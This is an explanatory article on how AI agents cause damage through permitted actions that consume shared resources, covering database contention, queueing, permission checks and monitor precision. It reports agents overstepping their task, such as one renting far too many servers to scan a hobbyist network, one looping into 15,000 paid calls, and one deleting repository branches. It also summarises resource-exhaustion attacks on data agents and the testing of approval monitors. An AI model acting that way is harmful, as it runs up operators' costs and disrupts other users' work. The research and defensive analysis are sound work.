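# Harm from permitted actions and resource-aware limits on AI agents

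## Background: agents, permissions and resources

A permitted action is one that an AI agent's credentials and rules allow, regardless of the consequences. Most permitted actions are harmless. But an agent can hold valid credentials, use only approved tools, alter no data, and still take up so much of a shared machine's capacity that other people's work stops. Permission systems for agents are mostly based on the action type, such as read, write, delete or the name of a tool. The type doesn't indicate how much of a resource the action uses or what else is happening at the time. Database engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have approached it by trying to score how much an action disturbs the world.

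### Agents and tool calls

The term "agent" has no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a workable one: an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other programs or messaging other agents. Data agents are especially relevant here. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data agent as one that takes a question in plain language, works out which database queries and scripts would answer it, runs them, and returns a chart, a table or a short report.

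The language model inside an agent runs nothing itself. It only produces text, and some of that text has the form of a request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle. An application sends the model the user's question along with a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes. The model replies with the name of a tool and a set of arguments. Ordinary code in the application then performs the operation, perhaps a database query or a file write, and sends the result back together with the conversation so far. The model reads the result and either requests another tool or gives its final answer. Each such request is a tool call. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the code.)

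An agent may repeat this cycle many times to answer a single question. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenAI's o3 model on 22 tasks that each required combining data from two databases. The model issued between twelve and thirteen database queries per attempt on average, many of them to find out which tables existed and what the columns held.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or retrieve something. The definition deliberately includes low-risk reads. A read doesn't change the data, but it still uses computing resources.

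### The permission check

Because the model only proposes actions, other software can intervene before they are executed. The central property of *Agentao* (2026), a design for the software that runs an agent, is that it keeps the selection of a tool separate from its execution. Surapani and colleagues justify this separation on the grounds that a language model cannot reliably determine what it is permitted to do, so its output should be an input to the authorization decision and never the decision itself.

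Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows what such a check looks like in practice. Anthropic documents six steps, and a call can meet its fate at any of them:

1. Hooks, which are scripts the operator has written, can deny the call.
2. Deny rules block whatever matches them, even if a hook has approved it.
3. Ask rules send matching calls to the operator's application for confirmation.
4. The permission mode, a global setting, approves some classes of call outright, such as file edits.
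5. Allow rules approve the tools the operator has listed.
6. Anything still undecided goes to a function that the operator supplies.

At the fifth step, some calls pass without a rule, including read-only shell commands. Rules can name particular folders and commands as well as tools. As documented, though, none of the built-in steps estimates how much processor time or memory a call will take. An operator could add such an estimate through a hook, but would have to supply the method for making it.

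Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which a second model reviews tool calls in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fixed list of tools, such as file reads and text search, skips this review because they "can't modify state". Exempting them is a sensible way to reduce the number of reviews if the danger lies in changing things.

### A query that breaks no rule

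Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a production database, the live one its website depends on. Sales have dropped, and a manager asks the company's data agent why. The agent has a read-only role, so it can read rows but can't add, change or delete them. To look for an explanation, it runs a join, a query that matches rows in one table with rows in another, on the order lines and the log of page views. Both tables are very large, and the database has to read all of both. The join takes processor time, memory and disk capacity that the checkout needs while customers are placing orders. Pages hang, payments time out, and the shop slows to a halt.

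The agent obeyed every rule. Its query tool was on the allow list, and the database checked and allowed its role's access to both tables. Joining those tables may well have been the right way to answer the manager's question. The problem was contention, the competition for a shared resource in which one user's consumption delays or stops another's work.

Liu and colleagues imagine agents given an ordinary task, finding out why profits on coffee beans in Berkeley fell. They expect this one task to produce an enormous number of queries, many of them wasteful. When they had a model make fifty independent attempts at each problem in a standard set of database questions, often less than 10 to 20% of the pieces of work were distinct, and the rest were duplicates.

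Read-only access is also a common compromise for agents near live systems. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes agents that have only a read-only view of production, and recommends giving them a richer read-only interface with an audit trail rather than raw database credentials. This is a reasonable way to protect the data, but read-only queries can still overload the machine unless something else limits the load.

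The agent is also poorly equipped to predict which queries will cause trouble. Wang and colleagues point out that a model has little information about table sizes or how values are distributed, and that a few very common values in the column used to join two tables can increase the resources a query uses by orders of magnitude. They are concerned with an attacker who plants such values, but the shop's data may contain them without any attack. At least one catalogue of agent risks, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), already lists database overload from inefficient operations. Its remedies include checking the efficiency of agent-written queries before they reach production.

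### Allowed, costly, damaging

Whether the rules allow the shop query, what it will consume, and what damage it will do are three separate questions. Consumption means what an action uses up, which may be processor time, memory, locks on data, the tokens of text that model providers charge for, or money. Damage means the loss it causes to the operator or to anyone else. None of the three answers can stand in for another, because each such substitution fails in some fairly simple case.

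The query is allowed but damaging. If the same query ran at three in the morning on a separate copy of the database, it would consume about as much, but no customer would wait for it. High consumption therefore does not imply damage, and an action that consumes little can still do harm. According to an entry in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a program, from a remote code repository. Such a deletion takes one short command and almost no computing. A rule can also forbid something harmless. For example, the shop's read-only role would stop the agent from saving its interim results in a scratch table that nobody else uses.

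Damage like the shop's also differs from irreversibility, which is easier to count. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million tool calls from its public interface and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, typically emails to customers. This gives a rough idea of how rare one kind of serious action is. A query that stalls a checkout would probably not have been counted, because the lost orders never reach the database, which is unchanged once the query ends.

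### Two traditions

Databases have long had to ration shared machines among authorized users. Transactions, which are short operations such as placing an order, typically compete with analytical queries, which read large amounts of data to answer questions about the business. In the experiments in *Polynesia* (2021), transaction throughput fell by 31.3% when analytical queries ran alongside, mostly through contention for memory, even with the overhead of keeping the data consistent set to zero. *Adaptive HTAP through Elastic Resource Scheduling* (2020) reports drops of up to 55%. These research systems were designed for both workloads, so an ordinary shop database could fare worse. The main responses are to predict the resources a query will need and to use that prediction in admission control, which decides in advance whether to run, delay, redirect or refuse a request. A query may have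 to wait even if its user has done nothing wrong. Agents make rationing harder because, as *Towards Effective Orchestration of AI x DB Workloads* (2026) notes, they may send several queries in parallel to explore alternatives or retry failures, and the load arrives in bursts.

Since about 2016, alignment researchers studying the design of goals have worked on a related problem, how to stop an agent from causing changes that nobody asked for. The standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room, because its goal is only to reach the other side. Nobody could list everything the robot should leave alone, so the researchers looked for a general penalty on side effects, the changes an agent causes that its task did not require. Their proposals, known as impact measures, score how much an action changes the world, or what can still be achieved in it, against a baseline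 such as the agent doing nothing. Engineers face a similar problem with present-day agents. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behavior, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges how far the effects will reach, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a private test copy. The shop query looks most like an honest mistake. It is less clear whether an impact measure would catch it, because the database, unlike the vase, recovers.

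### Precision, recall and rare events

Any method of foreseeing damage, from either tradition, will flag some harmless actions and miss some harmful ones. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. A method that flags every action has perfect recall but is useless, because it doesn't separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

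Recall is easier to measure than precision, because a test needs only harmful cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the automatic reviewer blocked 89%, a large difference in recall. The experiment could not measure precision for either, because every planted command was dangerous.

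Precision depends on how often harm occurs in the first place, the base rate, and here intuition tends to fail. Take a reviewer with the error rates that Anthropic measured for an earlier version of its automatic mode. It missed 17% of harmful actions, a figure from only 52 cases, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Suppose agents make 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 are harmful. The reviewer catches 83 of the 100. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless calls. Of roughly 483 blocked calls, 83 deserved it, so precision is 17%. If only ten of the 100,000 calls were harmful, the reviewer would catch about eight and still block 400 by mistake, and precision would fall to 2%. The reviewer is equally good in both cases. In symbols, with base rate π, recall R and false alarm rate F:

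precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless F is smaller still.

Security engineers have long known that when intrusions are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer site that logs a million records a day, about twenty of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two in three alarms to be genuine. Evaluations of agent monitors still tend to hide this effect. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven such evaluations. At an attack rate of 2%,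 one of their own detectors, which had scored respectably on the usual measure, raised about twelve false alerts for every true one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found the same problem with agents that fail silently, and concluded that their monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it.

The precision a detector needs depends on what happens after it flags something. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, and something similar seems to happen with permission prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. By contrast, an agent can often try another route after a false refusal, and a query held for ten minutes until the machine is less busy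 is only delayed. The base rate of harmful queries also changes with the time of day and the load, since the join that stops the shop at midday is harmless at night.

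## How a permitted action does damage by using resources

An action does damage by consumption when the loss comes from what the action uses up, not from what it changes or reveals. One test is to ask whether the loss would still have happened if processor time, memory and money were unlimited. The shop's customers would not have noticed the agent's join, so their lost orders count as damage by consumption. The branches that an agent deleted from Anthropic's repository would still be gone, so that loss has a different cause.

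A permitted action can cause a loss by spending money or by competing with other work for the same machine. Spending is a loss only to the extent that the work was worth less than it cost, so a $50 query that explains a slump in sales may be worth the money. The harm from competing for a machine depends on how busy the machine already is, so a join that slows other queries during the day can be harmless at night.

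### Why a small load can cause a long wait

Take a server that handles 100 requests a second on average, one at a time and in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, λ of them a second on average, and the time each one needs also varies at random (in the standard model, both the gaps between arrivals and the processing times follow an exponential distribution). Queueing theory then gives the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion, as long as λ is below 100:

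mean time in the system = 1 / (100 − λ) seconds

With 50 arrivals a second, the mean response time is 20 milliseconds, half of it processing and half waiting. If an agent adds four requests a second, the mean rises to 1/46 of a second, or about 22 milliseconds, and nobody notices. With 95 arrivals a second, the mean is 200 milliseconds, and the same four extra requests raise it to 1,000. The agent uses 4% of the server's capacity in both cases.

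The formula also gives the delay that one more request causes for other requests. The average number of requests in the system is λ times the mean time, or λ/(100 − λ). The derivative of this with respect to λ is the total time that an extra request adds. Subtracting the time that the extra request itself spends in the system leaves λ/(100 − λ)² seconds of delay for the others.

| Arrivals per second | Mean time | Mean time with four more per second | Delay to others from one extra request |
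|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 22 ms | 0.02 s |
| 80 | 50 ms | 63 ms | 0.2 s |
| 90 | 100 ms | 167 ms | 0.9 s |
| 95 | 200 ms | 1,000 ms | 3.8 s |

At 95 arrivals a second, a request that takes the server ten milliseconds adds a total of almost four seconds to other users' waits. At 100 or more, the mean wait never stabilizes, and the queue keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts.

Real databases run many queries at once, and requests tend to come in bursts, which generally makes waits longer than the formula predicts. But the means in the table are long-run values that take several minutes to build up near full capacity, so a brief burst does less harm than the last row suggests. The table's numbers are rough, but waits rise steeply near full capacity in most kinds of queue.

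### One large query, many small ones

The shop's join is an example of the simplest mechanism, in which a single action uses much of a machine's capacity. Suppose the join fully occupies the same server for 30 seconds. If 50 requests arrive each second, 1,500 are waiting when it finishes. The server then handles 100 a second while 50 more arrive, so it takes another 30 seconds to catch up, and about 3,000 requests are delayed in total. If 95 requests arrive each second, 2,850 are waiting when the join finishes, and the line shrinks by only five a second. Catching up then takes nine and a half minutes, and about 57,000 requests are delayed. The average delay is about 15 seconds in both cases, but the second case delays nineteen times as many requests.

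Databases usually divide the machine's capacity among queries instead of running them one at a time, so a large query is more likely to slow the others than to stop them. If the join took half the capacity, the mean response time for a shop receiving 40 requests a second would rise from 17 to 100 milliseconds, which is probably tolerable. At 60 requests a second, the backlog would grow by ten requests every second until the join ended.

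Many small actions can add up to the same load. In the earlier example, the agent sent four requests a second that took ten milliseconds each, and each would have looked normal if checked individually. The requests may also come from different agents. Ten agents that each send one request every two seconds add five requests a second, enough to push the server from 95 requests a second to its limit. The damage can't sensibly be attributed to any one of these requests, which is a problem for any system that approves or refuses actions individually.

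### Holding a resource while others wait

An action can also do damage by holding a resource that others need, even if it uses almost no processor time. When a database transaction changes a row, it typically locks the row until the transaction ends, so that two users can't make conflicting changes. Suppose an agent updates the stock record of a popular product, and the language model then takes 20 seconds to produce the next step while the transaction is still open. If five customers a second try to buy that product, 100 checkout requests will be waiting for the lock by the end, each occupying a database connection. If the database accepts only 100 connections, the next customer can't connect, even to buy something else. The processor is nearly idle throughout, so a monitor that tracked only processor time would miss the problem.

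A read-only role removes most, but not all, of this risk. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a long-running read blocks changes to the table's structure, such as adding a column, though not other reads or ordinary writes. Once such a change is waiting, later queries on the same table must wait behind it. An agent's slow report can therefore make a table unusable if an engineer starts a routine upgrade while it runs. A large query also keeps its working memory until it finishes, so other queries may have to use the much slower disk or may fail.

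### Retries

When software retries failed requests, it increases the load on the server. If a fraction f of attempts fails and every failure leads to another attempt, each original request produces 1/(1 − f) attempts on average. A server that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80 original requests a second therefore reaches capacity when one in five attempts fails. Requests then begin to time out, which raises the failure rate and causes more retries, so the overload can continue after its original cause is gone.

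Retry limits help, but they multiply when several layers of software each have their own. If an agent calls a failing tool up to four times, and the client library makes up to four attempts per call, the database may receive sixteen attempts at the same query. Ordinary retry code repeats the same request, but an agent can also retry with a rewritten query, which a check for exact duplicates would miss.

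### Money that does not come back

The shop regains its capacity when the join ends, but money spent on a wasted computation is lost unless the provider agrees to refund it. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how soon somebody notices.

Programs were running up unexpected bills before AI agents existed. The FinOps Foundation, a body for people who manage cloud spending, describes a program that got stuck in a loop on Lambda, a service in Amazon's AWS cloud that runs small programs on demand and charges for their use. The charges for Lambda and a connected analytics service came to over $10,000, while Lambda alone had never exceeded $500 a month. In July 2023, AWS added a check that drops requests once a function that appears to be calling itself has run more than 16 times. This works for loops with a recognizable form, but it is less clear that it would work for an agent that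 makes no progress while taking different steps each time.

Billing information also tends to arrive late. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), AWS's cost data can be up to 24 hours old, and customers' spending alerts use the same data. A customer who watches only costs may therefore first learn of an overnight mistake from the credit card company. Records of what an account did, such as renting a server, are available within minutes.

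InfoQ's article covers one incident with a runaway agent and another in which attackers stole access keys from a three-person agency. The attackers ran up $14,000 in a day on paid language models, when the agency's normal bill was $10 to $15 a month. The theft was a crime, so it belongs to a different category of harm, but a permission check would have treated the two cases similarly. The stolen keys were valid and gave full access to Amazon's service for running AI models, so the credentials allowed each call.

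### The accounting agent

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, describes the best-known runaway bill of 2026. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarizes the case, which involved no attacker. A global financial-services provider, unnamed in the summary, had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data, and the tool it called to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the problem, and in under an hour made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, costing about $50,000. It also disrupted live business transactions.

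These figures work out to a little over four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. Neither number would stand out much by itself. A company that uses expensive models might well pay $3 for a difficult analysis, and four requests a second is a light load for most servers.

Every step in Churchill's summary appears to have been permitted. The company had given the agent direct read and write access to its internal billing databases. Reading the ledger and calling the formatting tool were part of the job, and nothing in the summary suggests that the paid calls went beyond the agent's credentials. Churchill concludes that the company failed to specify when the agent should stop, and recommends a spending limit that software checks before each paid call.

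The disrupted transactions are harder to classify. Churchill attributes them to the agent's write access, which probably means the agent changed or locked records that other processes needed. If so, removing write access would have protected the transactions but not reduced the $50,000 bill. But heavy traffic alone could also have disrupted them by slowing the billing system, and then a read-only role would have prevented neither loss. The summary doesn't establish which happened. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the same Mandiant document as Churchill's article, so the two articles don't independently confirm each other.

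### The DN42 scan

More is known about an agent that tried to scan DN42, a network hobbyists run to practice internet engineering. Lan Tian, a network engineer, described the episode in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), and InfoQ later summarized it. The operator, a different person, gave the agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for a port scan, which checks which machines on a network respond and what services they offer.

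Most machines on DN42 are small rented servers, but the agent set out to scan at 20 gigabits a second with spare capacity in case of failure. It rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. Each server had a connection of 22.5 gigabits a second, so any one of them could have reached the target speed. The agent then applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole installation. A day later the operator found a charge of $6,531.30, which AWS eventually reduced to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough.

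The agent's AWS credentials permitted all of this, since they let it create servers of any size, any number of times. Renting a server was also a reasonable step for the task, so a rule based only on the type of action would have had to allow it. The mistakes were the size of the servers and the repeated rentals. A rule could have prevented the first fairly easily, because AWS lets customers forbid expensive classes of server, as a consultant quoted by InfoQ recommends. Repetition is harder to prevent this way, since an agent restricted to small servers could still rent many of them.

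Full access to an AWS account gave the agent no rights over other people's machines, so whether it was entitled to scan the network is a separate question. The DN42 community responded by banning the agent and adopting a rule that only real people may take part. The rule was new, so the agent hadn't broken it, but the members had hardly consented either. Members also interfered with the agent. Lan Tian's account has chapters on gaslighting it and having fun with it, so it is difficult to say how much of the episode reflects what an agent would do undisturbed.

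These incidents show that an agent can run up a loss of thousands of dollars with no attacker involved and without exceeding its credentials. Two incidents are not enough to tell how common such failures are, especially since people write about surprising bills and not uneventful runs, and both operators had given their agents unusually broad access.

### How agents load a database differently from people

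A person who queries a database usually reads the result and thinks before sending another query. If a hundred analysts each pause for a minute between queries, together they send fewer than two queries a second. A hundred agents that each pause for two seconds send about fifty. The agents would use half the capacity of the server in the queueing example, while the analysts would put only a trivial load on it.

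An agent that sends its queries one at a time slows down when the database does, because it has to wait for each answer, and this limits the harm. The limit weakens when an agent sends queries in parallel, or gives up on a slow query and sends another while the first is still running. Liu and colleagues note that a single agent could in theory issue hundreds or thousands of requests a second. The agents they recorded sent only about a dozen in a whole attempt at a task, so the theoretical figure is best read as a warning about what parallel agents could do.

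The number of queries is likely to grow because more queries produce better answers. Liu and colleagues tested this on a standard set of database questions with two fairly small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In one version, several agents attempted each question independently, and another agent chose among their solutions. In the other, a single agent kept issuing queries until it accepted the result. The success rate rose with the number of requests in both versions, by 14 to 70%. An operator who wants accurate answers therefore has a reason to allow more attempts, and if the database is shared, the extra queries take capacity from other users.

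The researchers also labeled each query that OpenAI's o3 model made when it had to combine two databases. The model averaged 12.67 queries per attempt, using about seven to explore tables and columns, 4.28 to try part of a solution, and only 1.26 to attempt the whole solution. About half of the 44 attempts ended in a correct answer, so o3 made roughly 25 queries for each correct answer. An analyst who knew the databases well could have skipped most of the exploration.

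Some of this load is avoidable. When the researchers gave the model hints, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38 queries. The hints took very little effort, but more than four-fifths of the queries remained. Avoiding duplicate work among parallel attempts could save more. An ordinary database that treats fifty attempts as unrelated may repeat most of the work each time, whereas one that detected the repeats could in principle do each piece of work once and share the result.

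Liu and colleagues want databases redesigned around these habits. An agent would send a short description of its purpose with its queries, so that the database could give a rough answer to an exploratory question and save exact computation for the final one. The database could also report a query's estimated resource use before running it, and suggest a narrower query, such as one covering California instead of the whole United States. This is a research agenda, and they had not built the complete system. It relies on the agent to describe its needs accurately and respond sensibly to advice about resource use, so it looks better suited to reducing waste than to guaranteeing other users their share.

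Updates can also cause problems by locking records. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for a replacement crew for a delayed flight. It might try many assignments, each with dozens of changes to several databases, and undo all but one. If it used ordinary transactions on the live system, it could hold locks on the crew records while it compared the options. Liu and colleagues suggest avoiding this by letting agents work on separate branches of the data.

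### Expensive queries and endless chains

Wang and colleagues examined what happens when somebody deliberately exploits these tendencies. They identified eight weaknesses in data agents, two of which directly concern resource consumption. The first is uncontrolled query cost. A single query can comply with every policy and still use an extreme amount of computing resources, because nothing reliably checks how much it will use before it runs. In their example, an agent asked to compare every customer with every similar customer may join a 30-million-row table with itself, which creates about 450 trillion possible pairs. The person asking may mean no harm and may not know that the request is unreasonable.

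The second weakness, unbounded query chains, is that an agent can keep issuing queries that each use few resources indefinitely. At each step, thorough analysis looks much like a pointless search, and the agent has no reliable rule for when to stop. The accounting agent's loop fits this description quite well, although it began with a failed tool rather than a malicious request.

Wang and colleagues compared the tokens and time an agent used under attack with those it used for a harmless task on the same database. They counted an attack as successful if either figure rose more than fivefold. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against four open-source agents and two commercial services, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent. The first column covers uncontrolled query cost, and the other two cover unbounded chains.

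| System | One expensive query | Many low-value lines of inquiry | Repetitive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| DB-GPT | 32% | 28% | 56% |
| DeepAnalyze | 60% | 68% | 24% |
| LAMBDA | 36% | 48% | 52% |
| Databricks Genie | 24% | 76% | 80% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 16% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 25 tests, so small differences mean little. DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database, so its low figures are not a sign of good protection. The results for the two commercial services also deserve less weight, because Wang and colleagues could not obtain the token counts and running times needed to calculate amplification and report only success rates.

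Running time increased most in LAMBDA, where resource-intensive queries took on average 46.2 times as long as the harmless task. This probably understates the effect, because eight of the runs exceeded the 30-minute time limit. In one of them, the agent had combined every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows, so the result would have had about 190 trillion, which would take more than two days to produce even at a billion rows a second. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a query once it had started, so the agent stopped responding.

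Nine of LAMBDA's 25 attempts at a resource-intensive query exceeded the fivefold threshold, and eight of those also exceeded twentyfold, so only one fell between the two. DeepAnalyze's results were spread more gradually, with 60% above fivefold, 40% above tenfold and 20% above twentyfold.

These results measure resource consumption. The open-source agents ran in isolated environments with resource caps and no production data, so the tests could not measure delays to customers. The success rates are for requests designed to cause trouble and can't be used to estimate how often ordinary questions would do the same.

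A better language model seems to help, but unevenly. Wang and colleagues tested DB-GPT with four models, changing only the language model. Attacks meant to trigger expensive queries succeeded 32% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2, 24% with Gemini 3 Flash, 12% with GPT-5.2 and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The order was different for attacks meant to draw the agent into low-value lines of inquiry, where Gemini had the lowest success rate, at zero, and GPT-5.2 the highest, at 32%. None of the four models resisted every attack on resources, and an operator who chose one because it resisted expensive queries could still end up with an agent that keeps pursuing low-value inquiries.

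## What the type of an action reveals about its harm

Permission rules based on an action's type are easy to write, take almost no time to apply, and protect data fairly well. Much less can be inferred from the type about damage from consuming resources, although how much less depends on the operation and on how finely the rule divides operations into types.

### Roles, allowlists and hints

Database administrators usually restrict an agent through its role, a named set of privileges. To let an agent read a shop's orders in PostgreSQL but not change them, an administrator grants its role the SELECT privilege on the orders table and withholds INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE. The administrator can also restrict the role to certain columns or rows. Within those limits, the same privilege covers both looking up a single order by its number and joining the whole table with another. The administrator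 can set a default time limit on the role's queries, but the role can change that setting in its own session, so it is a weak restraint on an agent that writes its own queries.

Coding agents make a similar distinction between tools. Claude Code, for example, lets read-only shell commands run without a rule. Many agents also reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs. The program that offers the tools, called the server, can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The application that runs the model, called the client, can use these hints to decide whether to ask the user first. The table combines the definitions in the current MCP schema with the uses suggested in a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

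| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy or overwrite things as well as add them | True | Show a warning |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect on the environment | False | Retry after a failure |
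| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

None of these hints indicates how much processor time, memory or money a call will use. The schema has a cost setting, but it is for choosing a language model, and the protocol's maintainers have deprecated it. A server could publish an estimate of resource use in a free-form metadata field, but an off-the-shelf client would ignore a field it didn't recognize.

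The defaults are cautious about changes, so a client should treat a tool without hints as one that may destroy data and reach the outside world. They include no equivalent caution about consumption, and the shop's query tool would correctly carry the read-only hint regardless of how much capacity it used. The advice on retries has a similar gap, because repeating an idempotent call is safe for the data but still uses capacity each time.

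The accuracy of hints also depends on the honesty of whoever wrote the server. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious server could label a tool read-only and then use it to delete files. The maintainers therefore recommend sandboxes and network controls wherever an operator needs a guarantee.

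They also acknowledge that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. A tool that searches email may be harmless by itself but dangerous alongside untrusted web pages and a way to send messages out, because an attacker could plant instructions that make the agent leak private data. A working group is considering whether software should evaluate some annotations when a tool is called instead of fixing them in advance. Such an annotation could in principle include a query's expected running time. However, the maintainers' examples concern data theft, and their post leaves the question open.

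### Permissions for particular resources and periods

Some researchers want permissions that are more specific than "read" or "write". *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines a permission as a set of resources paired with an action. A calendar's developer, for example, arranges its contents by year, month and day, and supplies a function that works out from a call's arguments which parts the call needs. For each action, AC4A subtracts the parts the user has granted from the parts the call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains. If a call needs to read January and February but the user has granted only January, AC4A refuses it. In a flight-booking demonstration, an agent with permission to read June 2026 could check that month's availability, but couldn't read July or add an event in June.

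This offers some control over amount. A user can grant access to one day instead of a year, or to the five most recent credit card transactions. But the permission lasts until somebody removes it, and AC4A doesn't limit how many times the agent can use it. Sharma and Grossman define reading broadly, as any operation that makes resources visible without modifying them, including searches and queries of any size. They acknowledge that a condition such as "purchases under $200" is difficult to express, and plan to add comparisons of values. They demonstrate the design in two case studies but don't measure how often it prevents harm.

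*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses how long a permission lasts. Coding agents often keep access to a file for an entire task when they need it for only one step. The paper's system, PORTICO, starts with a narrow set of permissions and a written contract that lists what the agent may request later. In one example, the agent must add a timeout setting that affects two source files. It starts with access to the first file and requests access to the second when needed. PORTICO issues a temporary handle for that file and the permitted operations, and withdraws the handle when the tests pass. The agent can't extend the grant by writing that it needs more time, because only trusted events, such as a test result or a person's approval, affect the grant.

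In ten runs where the agent tried to reread a file after the relevant step was over, PORTICO refused every attempt, while an otherwise identical system without revocation allowed them all. Santos-Grueiro also compared PORTICO with a fixed list of allowed tools in 17 scenarios that placed forbidden resources within the agent's reach. With the fixed list, 82% of runs included a forbidden effect, compared with none under PORTICO. PORTICO's zero is weak evidence, since the same contract determined both what the system blocked and what counted as a violation. The 82% also reflects the deliberate placement of forbidden resources within reach. On fourteen tasks in real software projects, no agent caused a forbidden effect, even with full access. PORTICO's restrictions also reduced the number of ordinary coding runs completed, from 180 of 185 with the fixed list to 161.

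PORTICO describes each operation by its tool, privilege, resource, effect, purpose and phase of the task. The phase is a circumstance, but it reflects the agent's progress rather than the load on a machine. The description doesn't include how much of a resource an operation consumes, and Santos-Grueiro did not test the system on databases. PORTICO might still be adaptable, because if a passed test can end a grant, a load alarm could presumably end an agent's permission to run large queries. Someone would first have to define "large".

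### Why a type rule must make mistakes

The case against relying on type to foresee damage has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A type rule makes the same decision about every action of a type.
2. Actions of one type differ greatly in consumption.
3. The damage that a given action does depends on the state of the system.
4. Therefore, some types contain both harmful and harmless actions, and a rule for such a type must either allow harmful ones or block harmless ones.

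The first premise follows from the definition of a type rule. The shop example illustrates the second, since a ten-millisecond lookup and a 30-second join are both reads, but the join occupies the server 3,000 times as long. The queueing model supports the third, since the same request delays other users 190 times as much at 95 arrivals a second as at 50.

A difference in either consumption or system state would be enough for the conclusion, but the two call for different remedies. If reads differed only in consumption, an administrator could write separate rules for small and large reads. This doesn't help when the damage depends on the state of the system. The text of the shop's join is the same at noon as at three in the morning, so any rule based only on the request must treat both cases the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

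The argument is valid, but it shows only that errors must occur, and a rule that makes a few minor errors may be adequate. Whether a type rule is adequate depends on how rare the harmful actions are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Ten thousand reads

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 reads, of which five cause an outage. A rule that allows reads lets all five outages happen. A rule that blocks reads prevents the outages but also refuses 9,995 harmless reads, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 0.05%. Blocking a random half of the reads would prevent 2.5 outages on average, at the same precision. In general, the precision of a rule based only on type can't be expected to exceed the base rate of harm for that type, because harmful and harmless actions of the same type look identical to the rule.

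The operator can still decide by comparing costs. Blocking every read prevents five outages but refuses 9,995 harmless reads, so it is worthwhile if one outage costs more than 1,999 times as much as one refusal. Suppose each read is worth a dollar to the shop and each outage costs $10,000. The outages then cost $50,000 and the harmless reads are worth $9,995, so the shop should block every read. But a data agent that can't read is useless, so this amounts to not using the agent. The type rule can't allow most of the harmless reads while preventing most of the outages.

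Asking a person to approve each read would produce 10,000 prompts. Reviewers with the same 13.6% recall as Anthropic's testers would prevent, on average, fewer than one of the five outages. They might do worse, because a harmful read may look the same as a harmless one.

### Refining the type

Administrators can write rules that treat reads differently depending on a call's arguments, such as the tables it names or the number of rows it requests. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much such rules could help with the same 10,000 reads. Suppose 200 of the reads, including four of the five harmful ones, join very large tables. Suppose also that only ten of those 200, including the same four, run while the server is busy.

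| Rule | Reads blocked | Outages prevented | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block all reads | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 100% |
| Block joins of very large tables | 200 | 4 | 2% | 80% |
| Block those joins only when the server is busy | 10 | 4 | 40% | 80% |

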